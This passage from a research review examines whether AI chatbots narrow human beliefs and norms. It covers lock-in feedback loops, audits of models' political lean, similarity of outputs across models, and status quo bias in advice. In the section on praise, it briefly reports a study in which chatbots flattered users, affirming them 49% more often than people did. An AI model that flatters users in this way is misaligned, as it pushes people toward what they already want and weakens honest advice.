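The models of spread described so far assume that the AI stays the same while people change. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider a loop in which developers train AI models on what people write, people absorb the models' answers, and developers train the next models on what people write afterward. They define lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

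Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user takes measurements and also consults the AI, whose estimate combines those of all the users. The users treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then takes in their exaggerated confidence and passes it on. Let *a* be the weight that the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and *b* the weight that each user gives to the AI's. Confidence that goes round the loop once comes back multiplied by (N − 1)ab, so the threshold is

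(N − 1)ab = 1

Everyone eventually finds the true value if the product is below the threshold, but above it, early errors outweigh all later evidence. When Qiu and colleagues set the product at 1.1, all 15 of their simulated populations became confident of a false value. With 100 users, the product crosses the threshold when both weights exceed 0.1. A real chatbot with millions of users may still fall below the threshold because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give less weight to each individual as a group grows. They add that fact-checking and AI abilities that do not depend on human data make lock-in less likely. These safeguards are weaker for contingent norms, such as how often to phone one's mother, because nobody can measure which answer is correct.

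Qiu and colleagues also simulated the feedback loop with language models. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano hold opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consult an authority, played by the same model, that summarised what they all thought. On each of four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The Friedkin-Johnsen model cannot produce this result from moderate starting opinions, because it averages the opinions people hold and hear, and an average cannot fall outside their range. However, the simulated people were language models told to trust the authority.

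Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations from some 167,000 people over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' own messages. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. A stricter analysis of the most active users also pointed downwards on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and do not know why the drops occurred.

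*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) reaches a milder conclusion about retraining. In its model, each writer uses a mixture of their own preferred style and the AI's, with the same weight *k* on the AI's style for everyone. Once the styles settle, the difference between any two writers' styles is 1 − *k* times the difference between their preferred styles, so with *k* = 0.5 every difference is halved. Retraining the shared AI on the writers' texts changes the style they converge towards, but not this factor.

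Their authors never lose their preferred styles, while the users in Qiu and colleagues' model have no lasting differences. Whether feedback makes a population less diverse therefore depends heavily on whether people's preferences remain stable. If years of writing with an AI made people prefer its style, their preferences would protect against narrowing less with each round of feedback.

Personalisation can preserve variety too. Suppose each author has a separate copy of the AI, and a share *ρ* of the feedback to each copy comes from its own author and the rest from everybody. The remaining difference between authors is (1 − *k*)/(1 − *ρk*) of the original. With *k* = 0.5, this is 75% at *ρ* = 2/3 and 100% at *ρ* = 1. Qiu and colleagues are less optimistic about personalisation because it replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

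Thejaswi and colleagues also model why people would conform. Writing like the AI makes a text easier to read and may please reviewers, but the writer loses some individuality and everyone else's style becomes a little less distinctive by comparison. Writers in the model ignore this effect on others, so they conform at least as much as is best for the group. In some cases everyone conforms although the group would do best if nobody did. If readers and writers place no value on distinctiveness, the same convergence is simply useful standardisation. The model concerns style rather than opinion, and nobody has yet estimated its parameters from real writing.

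### When people stop learning for themselves

A population can also lose variety because its members no longer look for anything unusual. Andrew Peterson calls this knowledge collapse, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition of it as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. In his model, as Tsirtsis and colleagues summarise it, an AI systematically leaves out information far from the average, and people who rely on it converge on a narrow part of the truth. The narrowing occurs because information is easier to get from AI than from alternatives such as libraries. People who still make the effort to find rarer sources would therefore slow it.

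*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how shared knowledge could collapse even if AI models have no framing bias. A good decision combines general knowledge, which a community shares, with knowledge of one's own circumstances. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who needs to understand stocks and bonds but also her own tolerance for risk. People usually learn both together, and their efforts add a little to what everyone knows. An AI that gives accurate personal advice removes much of the reason to make that effort, and shared knowledge stops growing. The same could happen with family quarrels. If a daughter talks hers over privately with an AI instead of with friends, her friends don't hear a story they could use later.

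In the model, general knowledge eventually vanishes if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their efforts, so more accurate advice can leave people worse off in the long run. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in the model. The MIT Stone Center also derives a drastic policy from it, which would temporarily ban AI agents to rebuild public knowledge and then permanently cap their accuracy.

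*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the model's result depends on how readily people reduce their efforts, which nobody has measured. It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and calls the proposed remedy politically infeasible. As partial evidence for the model, it cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline fits the idea that people share less once they can ask an AI, but it does not show that programmers as a group know less.

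*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an AI's design matters as well as how much people rely on it. The paper models an AI that pools people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data improves what people learn across a broad range of settings. If it updates more slowly, some weightings can. Local AIs trained on nearby or topic-specific data improve learning in every setting modeled. Replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one subject, even if it improves learning on others.

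## Audits: do different models lean the same way?

As the earlier arithmetic showed, rival chatbots offset one another's biases only if they do not all lean the same way. To check whether they do, researchers run audits in which they put the same questions to many models and compare the answers with one another or with those of a human group.

### Questionnaires

Many audits borrow multiple-choice questions from opinion polls, because pollsters have already put them to thousands of people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 1,498 Pew Research questions to compare nine models with 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people over 65. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer, which shows how often it would choose that answer if asked the question many times.

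To compare a model with a group, they calculated how many steps along the answer scale separate the two on average. With *N* possible answers, the match on one question is

match = 1 − (average number of steps)/(N − 1)

Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, while one that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

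On most topics, the models matched the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Ada, an OpenAI model without training on human feedback, matched very conservative people slightly better than very liberal ones (0.811 against 0.791). The newer text-davinci-003, which had received such training, matched very liberal people better than very conservative ones (0.711 against 0.661), but it matched every ideological group worse than Ada did. It tended to put nearly all its probability on a single answer, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. All nine models matched Mormons, widowed people and people over 65 poorly. The slant varied by topic, and even the generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

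### Written answers

Few people ask a chatbot to choose between options A and D, and a model's choice may not predict what it writes. The models in the previous section, for example, praised atheism when asked for a statement but edited posts against it. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) therefore built *IssueBench* from 3,916 writing requests in users' real conversations with chatbots. They removed the topics and combined each request with 212 political issues in neutral, positive and negative wordings, which produced about 2.49 million prompts. For the audit, they used 1,000 of the requests and drew five answers to each prompt, so every model wrote 5,000 texts about each neutrally worded issue. Another model sorted the texts on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against. It sometimes confused neighbouring points but almost never mistook a text in favour for one against.

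Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts fell into the same category. They tested eight models in November 2024. All eight had a default stance on more than 70% of the 212 issues, and their stances were very similar. GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 issues; it was neutral on 69 and took a side on 111. Few people would object to some of these stances, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as murder and white supremacy. Even without those 25, GPT-4o-mini took a side on at least 86 issues without being asked to. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight models were much closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters.

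A slant that appears across a thousand different requests is unlikely to come from how particular requests were worded. This is good evidence for the first part of the full claim, that models have consistent tendencies, at least when they write about politics.

### A voting guide and 48 referenda

A model that leans one way on general questions may not lean the same way on specific decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested this in Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals up to four times a year and the parties publish voting recommendations.

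He began with Smartvote, an online guide that Swiss voters use to compare their views with those of candidates. He asked 72 models its 75 questions from the 2023 election, in German, and gave them arguments for and against each proposal. He excluded eight budget questions, which had a different format, and six models, most of which had refused too many questions. He compared the remaining 66 models, from 27 families and five countries, with 184 members of the National Council, a chamber of the Swiss parliament.

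All 66 models fell in a narrow cluster left of the parliament's centre. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Barmettler found no sign that a model's position depended on its country of origin or on whether its developer had published the weights. The leading models of 19 families agreed with one another by 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians within the same party.

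That comparison may overstate how alike the models are. Barmettler scores the four answers as 0, 25, 75 and 100, and he measures agreement with a party by deducting points for the squared distance between answers. A "rather yes" and a "rather no" therefore count as 75% agreement, while a "yes" and a "no" count as 0%. If he used the same measure to compare models with one another, cautious answers alone would raise their measured agreement.

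Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official information on 48 referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to answer only Yes or No. In the main test, which used a brief German summary, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, so he analysed the other eight.

On the questionnaire, these models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party. On the referenda, they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Agreement shifted away from the left in all eight models. How far left a model leaned on the questionnaire did not predict its lean on the referenda, although with so few models only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

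xAI's Grok 4.20 voted Yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, and Mistral Large on only 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so Barmettler attributes their No votes to an aversion to change rather than a political leaning.

He suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a specific law involves costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties, so a model that rejected more proposals would agree with them less often. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral, but it fits the other six models less well because none of them differed significantly from an even split between Yes and No.

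The models may also have memorised the referendum results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote in 47 of the 48 referenda. Barmettler argues that memorisation could not explain the shift to the centre, but it could if centrist parties are usually on the winning side. The models with known release dates matched the voters about as well in referenda held after their release, but this is only weak evidence against memorisation because there were few such referenda.

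For some models, the language of the question also changed the answer. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the votes, but Mistral did on only 50%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered Yes to 54% of the proposals in French and 94% in Italian.

### Mixed positions behind a moderate average

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, also found that the result depends on the test. They told 43 models to respond to 46 survey questions as an American voter, to 1,221 bills as a member of Congress, and to 1,749 cases as a Supreme Court justice. On the survey, every model they placed was on the Democratic side, but on the bills the models were spread across almost the whole range between the two parties. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models on the survey and among the most conservative on the bills.

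Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a model can look moderate overall because its strong positions on different issues offset one another. Mistral Large, for instance, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing, so its average would be a poor guide to the slant users see on any one issue. But their survey results only partly support this argument. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, while only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

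The study measured consistency by scoring each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculating the variance of each respondent's answers. If a share *p* of the answers is conservative, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who splits evenly. The median voter scored 0.79, equivalent to taking the opposite of their usual side on about 27% of questions. The models averaged 0.60, or about 18% of questions, almost exactly the figure for strong partisans.

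For bills and court cases, the researchers scored each answer by whether it matched the Republican or the Democratic majority. The models were much less consistent here, with a median variance of 0.66 on bills and 0.99, nearly an even split, on cases. By a similar measure, members of Congress scored 0.19 and justices 0.30. Aldahoul and colleagues note that the text of a bill or case rarely makes its political direction obvious. The inconsistency may therefore reflect missing context as much as a real mixture of positions. On the survey, where the direction is clearer, the models were neither mildly partisan nor unusually inconsistent.

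The survey positions stayed fairly stable when the researchers reworded the instruction or dropped the request to pretend to be a voter. Agreement with the original answers was about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Much of the shared lean seems to arise in the second stage of training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared versions of the Falcon, Llama and Qwen models from before and after that stage. Most of the earlier versions were close to the political centre. The later versions had all moved left, to near the average strong Democrat, and answered more consistently. Three families is a small sample, but they come from different developers, so the shift is not limited to one company.

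### Similar ideas and similar words

Models can also resemble each other in ways that a political scale does not capture. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. For 25 leading models, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising". On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each model had its own distinct answers.

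The similarity figures are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.1, but any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used data from Jiang and colleagues to compare answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and some of the averages between different models are hardly higher.

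Some repetition remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of pairs of answers from the same model passed that threshold, even with a setting meant to increase variety. In the revised version of their paper, they describe random pairs as only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that when 43 of the original models were asked for a metaphor for time, 90% of their 2,150 answers compared it to a river. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team measured how often people choose it, so it is still unknown whether models choose it more often than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues did collect a few answers from paid online participants, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

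Users can get somewhat more variety by rewording the request. In tests on 12 topics, the strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

### Chatbots compared with a web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) at the University of Copenhagen did compare models with an outside source. They tested 27 systems on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They used 200 request templates from the collection that Röttger and colleagues also used, and obtained about 1.7 million answers. A language model split these into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped those with the same meaning.

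Their measure of variety, Hill-Shannon diversity, comes from ecology, where it describes the variety of species. If p_i is the share of claims that belong to group *i*, the score is

D = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one of them makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, the score falls to about 2.6. A score twice as high means twice as much variety. Larger samples turn up more rare claims, so Wright and colleagues trimmed the samples to make them about equally complete.

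For their baseline, they typed each topic into Google and applied the same analysis to the text of up to 40 top results. Google averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, which is about 16% lower. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google, but 18.7% is how much higher Google's score is than GPT-5's. The true gap may be larger, because the sample of web pages was often less complete than the models' samples.

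The gap is much wider for a typical model. Models scored about 940 on average when they answered from their training alone, and about 1,600 when the researchers gave them relevant passages from the web. Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, with especially large gains for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, the claims covered significantly more of the English Wikipedia's content on national topics than of the local-language edition's.

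The baseline describes what is available on the web rather than what one person reads. Few people open 40 pages on a topic, and someone who reads only the first result may see less variety than someone who asks a chatbot several times. Some of the extra claims may also be false. The measure covers variety within each model's answers, so a low score does not show that different models repeat the same claims, or what a user gains by switching models.

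### What changes when a user switches provider

Aldahoul and colleagues came closer to answering that question. They took users' questions from 1,019 political conversations with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and put them to models from five other companies. Three further models labelled each answer conservative, neutral or liberal, and the researchers used the majority label. All three labelling models gave valid labels for 883 questions.

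| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 |

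Most answers were neutral, but every model leaned liberal on balance, so switching models usually changed the strength of the slant rather than its direction. The lean averages 13.7 points across the six rows, and a typical row differs from that average by about 6. If users had split equally among these models, the differences would have cancelled out, but their answers would still have leaned liberal by the average amount.

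Grok is a partial exception. Its overall lean was close to that of the old GPT models, but it gave twice as many conservative answers. On war and the military, it leaned conservative while all the others leaned liberal. A user asking about those subjects could therefore have found the opposite slant by switching to Grok.

These figures are rough, because the judges agreed with one another only moderately. According to the paper, the judges came from laboratories whose models did not write any of the new answers, but two of the three came from Anthropic and Mistral, which each had a model in the comparison. If the judges lean left, they may have classified some left-leaning answers as neutral. The original GPT answers came from much older models, so that part of the comparison mixes the effect of provider with the effect of age.

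Switching models can matter more when a user asks for a decision. Of the 48 referenda in Barmettler's study, GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 47 and Grok on only 29, so the two must have given opposite answers on at least 18, more than a third of the total.

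## Audits: what models praise, discourage and treat as normal

Norms are harder to spot in a chatbot's answer about an ageing father or an unfair boss than in one about a referendum, because personal questions do not look political. Researchers have audited answers to personal questions too, though usually with fewer models and rougher measures.

### How a norm can pass as neutral

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his father, who is 78 and unsteady on his feet, would like to move in with him and his wife, and asks what he should consider. Both answers below are constructed examples, not model output.

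An answer that assumes a norm of independence might read: "It's understandable to feel torn. Talk with your wife about your boundaries and what you can manage without burning out. You could look into assisted living, a home carer or a flat nearby. Be careful about agreeing out of guilt."

This answer assumes a norm of family duty: "It's lovely that he can turn to you. Talk with your wife about how to share the work. You could give him the spare room, convert the ground floor or take turns with your siblings. Be careful about leaving it too late, since a fall could force a hurried decision."

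Each answer would make one choice feel more natural, although neither contains an obvious falsehood or tells the man what to do. Both include warnings he didn't ask for, which place the burden of proof on different choices. After the independence answer, he has to satisfy himself that he is not acting out of guilt, and after the duty answer, that he is not putting things off. The duty answer also praises the father's wish, while the independence answer expresses sympathy for the son's doubts.

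The lists of options have a larger effect. The independence answer leaves out the possibility of the father moving in, and the duty answer offers only that. Neither argues against the options it leaves out, so the man has no argument to disagree with. Vocabulary can have a similar effect. "Boundaries" and "burning out" come from therapy and occupational health, and they present a view about what a son owes his father as a matter of health. A son who rejects the advice then seems careless of his health, when he may have a different idea of family.

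Another mechanism appears only across several answers. If the man's wife and sister also ask the chatbot, and all three get the independence answer, each may take the other two as confirmation. In Bicchieri's terms, they may revise their beliefs about what others approve of, even though all three consulted the same source.

### Which plans earn praise

Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, measured praise and criticism by telling models about plans instead of asking for their opinions. When he wrote in August 2024 that he was thinking of campaigning for Joe Biden, GPT-4o began with "That's great!" When he named Donald Trump instead, it called campaigning a significant decision that could be rewarding and challenging. One pair of answers proves little because answers to the same prompt vary, so Peterson ran three larger experiments on six models, selected in June 2024,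 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

GPT-3.5-turbo scored each answer as +1 if it praised or encouraged the plan, 0 if it only gave information, and −1 if it criticised the plan or urged the user to reconsider. For everyday moral actions, Peterson also wrote an opposite version of each plan and calculated

praise score = score for the plan − score for its opposite

If a model praises a plan to be a good person and criticises a plan to be a bad one, Peterson's score is 1 − (−1) = 2. A model that praised every plan would score 0. The subtraction removes indiscriminate praise and keeps the part that depends on the plan, which is useful because chatbots flatter. Futurism's *Paper Finds That Leading AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT and Claude Remain Incredibly Sycophantic* describes a Stanford study in which 11 models affirmed users 49% more often than other people did. Flattery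 pushes users towards whatever they already wanted, so its effects on the average opinion may partly cancel.

He took 108 actions from an earlier study in which 234 people had rated how moral each one was. On a scale from 0 to 1, smiling at a friend got 0.98 and misinforming a friend 0.18. He compared how the models and the people ranked the actions. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, the models scored from 0.65 (Llama 3) to 0.81 (GPT-3.5-turbo). Most of this praise therefore supported norms that the raters shared. The models perhaps ranked being a feminist higher than the raters did, and killing mosquitoes or borrowing books lower.

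The agreement may be weaker than it looks. The ratings had been public since 2021, so the models may have learned from them. Comparing rankings also does not measure severity, so a model could rank the actions in the same order as people do while disapproving of far more of them.

In the experiment on news outlets, users announced plans such as promoting or opposing an outlet on social media. GPT-3.5-turbo praised or criticised 88% of these plans, and most of the other models more than 70%, but Claude 3 Sonnet did so for only 35%. Right-leaning outlets received less praise overall. But outlets at both political extremes were also rated less reliable, and when Peterson controlled for reliability, the effect of ideology almost disappeared in most models. Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 still favoured the left somewhat. With a second set of ideology ratings, ideology affected Llama 3's responses more than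 reliability did.

The third experiment covered 398 political leaders. The models largely agreed on whom to praise, and Peterson found no sign that they favoured leaders from their developers' own countries.

His scoring may have counted some habitual phrases as disapproval. The instructions to GPT-3.5-turbo gave "it's important to consider" and a reminder that the decision is the user's as examples of criticism, although chatbots use such phrases very often. The subtraction removes any caution that a model attaches to every plan, but the figures for how often models took a stance still include it.

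Peterson also tried a few prompts in other languages. When he told GPT-4o that he had decided to leave a wife who was "emotionally incapable of love", it treated the decision as final in English and French, but in Arabic, Chinese and Russian it suggested that discussion or other steps might change his mind. He warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases. If the pattern held up, it would be a clear example of a contingent norm, because the model's advice about the same marriage would depend on the language of the prompt.

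### Advice about anger

Moral standards expressed implicitly in health terms are harder to count than praise. Monrad (2024) looked for such standards by asking ChatGPT when anger is appropriate and how people should express it. She was interested in what the sociologist Hochschild called feeling rules, the social rules about which feelings suit a situation.

Almost all the answers treated heated anger as a problem that could cause illness, damage relationships, lead to violence or reduce productivity. ChatGPT approved of calm, private conversation and recommended managing anger with deep breathing, humour, positive self-talk, meditation, a talk with a friend or therapy. For anger at work, it advised users to look for solutions, avoid venting to colleagues and keep their careers in mind. If the anger persisted, it suggested involving the personnel department or a mental health professional.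 It did not mention workers' rights, unions or collective protest.

Monrad argues that such advice makes anger private, calms it, and obliges the angry person to help find a constructive solution. It may prevent many pointless quarrels. But if a supervisor withholds overtime pay from a whole team, breathing exercises address only the anger, and a worker who avoids venting to colleagues may never learn that they share the complaint. Monrad adds that such rules make it easy to dismiss disadvantaged people as too loud to deserve a hearing.

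The study is one researcher's reading of one chatbot, in a version now at least two years old. Her account doesn't report how often each piece of advice appeared or compare the advice with what human advisers say. The advice also depends on the question, since someone who asks how to manage anger will naturally get advice about managing anger, while a question about unpaid overtime might have brought up unions. Monrad says the rules reflect the conventions of the English-speaking internet, and leaves open whether chatbots will spread them.

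### The same policy, described as existing or new

A stricter test changes one detail of a question and checks whether the advice changes. Wynes, Shah and Milardović did this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives an example from the study. A political staffer asks whether to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

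The researchers wrote 24 scenarios by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two wordings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in 1% steps and described each plan once as existing and once as new. They put the resulting 4,800 prompts to six chatbots. Another model sorted the 28,800 answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

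The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Each trade-off appeared in both versions, so the description must have changed the outcome in at least 36% of the pairs. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so a user who switched provider would probably have found the same caution about new plans. Two newer models from 2026 also showed it.

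Anthropocene's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. That overstates the result, because 70% is only about twice 34%. ScholarPeer explains that 7.5 is a ratio of odds. The overall percentages give a smaller odds ratio:

(0.70/0.30)/(0.34/0.66) ≈ 4.5

The higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between chatbots and scenarios.

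According to Anthropocene, the bias appeared whether the existing policy helped or harmed the climate. The norm is therefore that whoever wants a change must justify it. This may also be why some of Barmettler's models rejected so many referendum proposals. A questionnaire about environmental values could easily miss this norm. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of models' environmental attitudes, found a different tendency, in which models adjusted their answers to the user's declared ideology.

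People have this bias too. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large representative sample judged a town layout that put cycling and walking ahead of driving. Participants rated it lower if told it was planned than if told it was already in place. Models may have learned this bias from human writing, but they may also exaggerate it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models favored inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did.

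The models in that study also leaned towards answering "no", even when rewording the question made "yes" the equivalent answer. This could explain part of the climate result, because answering "no" preserves the status quo both when the question is whether to pause the turbines and when it is whether to repeal an existing pause. If a user instead asked whether to keep the existing pause, a model that favours "no" would advise scrapping it, whereas one that favours the status quo would advise keeping it.

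The chatbots showed less bias on everyday choices. Vegetarian or vegan dishes made up 40% of the recipes they suggested, and heat pumps made up 21% of the heating systems they recommended. The researchers saw no strong sign of status quo bias in either case. The chatbots were about four times as likely to recommend an electric car to users who said they had owned one, but the researchers call this result tentative. It could reflect flattery, or a reasonable guess that these users have somewhere to charge the car.

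In almost every region, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people there adopted them. The researchers suggest the training data may be out of date. If so, a chatbot could slow a change in norms without favouring either side, by presenting the habits of a few years ago as normal.

### Options that never appear

*Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?* (2024) examined what chatbots leave out when they discuss environmental problems. A University of British Columbia team asked two versions each of ChatGPT and Claude about nine such problems. According to t3n's *ChatGPT, Deepseek, Llama, Claude*, the team used 14 prompts about who was responsible, who was vulnerable and what would help, and collected about 1,500 answers in July 2023.

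The chatbots mostly proposed familiar measures, such as emissions taxes, cleaner technology and public education. UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* reports that the chatbots blamed governments far more often than businesses or financial organisations, and that almost none of the answers used the term "environmental justice". None proposed degrowth, the deliberate reduction of production and consumption. The researchers warned of a "dangerous incrementalism" if decision-makers relied on such answers. t3n later tried the prompts on Meta's Llama 3.2 and found much the same approach.

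Whether an omission counts as bias depends on what should have been included. The researchers think the environmental crisis calls for far-reaching change, so they see the omission of degrowth as a gap, though someone who expects degrowth to cause poverty would find it sensible. *Comparing advice on climate policy* used a different standard. It put the questions from a global survey of climate-policy experts to ChatGPT, and judged the answers mostly informative and less biased than those of experts from various disciplines. Both assessments could be right, because ChatGPT may have balanced the mainstream views of economists, political scientists and others while leaving out views that few of them hold. Users would then get a fair summary of expert opinion but little of the case against it.

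### From frequent wording to a standard

None of these audits shows that a chatbot's habits become norms among people. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes how that could happen with wording. It distinguishes a regularity, a common way of expressing something, from a norm, which people treat as the correct way. In its account, a model produces phrases, people or institutions choose some of them, and those stay in circulation. Later writers then encounter them as ordinary language, even if no model is retrained on them.

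Their main illustration is a school. Teachers adopt a model's phrases for feedback, reuse them in other classes and eventually write them into the marking criteria. Liapis and Panagopoulos list three signs that such phrases have become a norm:

- *Correction*: teachers or editors treat departures from the phrases as errors.
- *Expectation*: people expect others to use the phrases and believe that others expect the same of them.
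- *Codification*: the phrases enter templates, style guides or marking criteria.

Once this has happened, the phrases can persist without the model. A student may lose marks for different wording even if no one involved has used a chatbot that year.

On this account, text that models produce has no effect unless people reuse it, however much of it there is. An institution that codifies a phrase has far more influence than someone who uses it once in an email. People who choose from the same few models' suggestions tend to push in the same direction, and small pushes can add up, as in the earlier arithmetic. But if a model suggests what people would have written anyway, researchers who count words and phrases will find no change in their frequencies.

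Liapis and Panagopoulos call one consequence "provenance laundering". After someone adopts a model's phrase, listeners judge it by how much they trust that person. Readers may do the same with a friend's AI-edited post. If the man with the ageing father tells his sister that he needs boundaries, she attributes the phrase to him rather than to a chatbot.

Their paper is conceptual and does not claim that models create norms by themselves. They acknowledge that the paper's model considers one setting at a time, takes the available phrases as given and ignores the structure of social networks. They consider the evidence for changes in word frequency substantial, though it comes mainly from English and from academic or professional text. They know of only single-session experiments on changes in how people frame issues, and they cite no evidence yet of changes in concepts and no systematic evidence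 of the three signs.

They also say that the effect would be shallow if it never went beyond individual words, and that the explanation would fail if the same changes appeared where people hardly use AI, or if the phrases did not outlast the sessions that produced them. People may also resist the influence, as scientists seem to have done by avoiding "delve" after it became known as a word ChatGPT uses often.

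Even if this theory were fully confirmed, it would leave a gap in the argument about moral norms, because a change in how people talk may not change what they do. For example, a son may talk about boundaries for the rest of his life and still take his father in.

### Do users see these answers as neutral?

The University of British Columbia team thought that users would miss the slant in such answers. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* quotes their view that chatbots' "oracular way" of presenting information makes them an especially insidious source of bias, because a short answer in an authoritative tone can seem wise. This is plausible, but the team did not test it by asking users how neutral the answers seemed. Neither did Peterson, Monrad, or Wynes and colleagues.

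Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by showing one group only the independence answer about the ageing father, a second only the duty answer, and a third both. If people who saw one answer rated it as much more neutral than those who saw both, that would mean users overlook the slant until they see an alternative. Running the test in countries with different family customs would also show whether people notice a norm more readily when it is not their own.

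### Must every answer assume a norm?

A good adviser should sometimes praise or warn. Few people would want a chatbot to respond neutrally to a plan to misinform a friend. Some of the less widely shared norms also have good reasons behind them. It is often wise to calm down before a confrontation, and an existing policy may deserve some protection because people have made plans around it. Wynes and colleagues do not want developers to remove status quo bias altogether, since it can be useful in some contexts.

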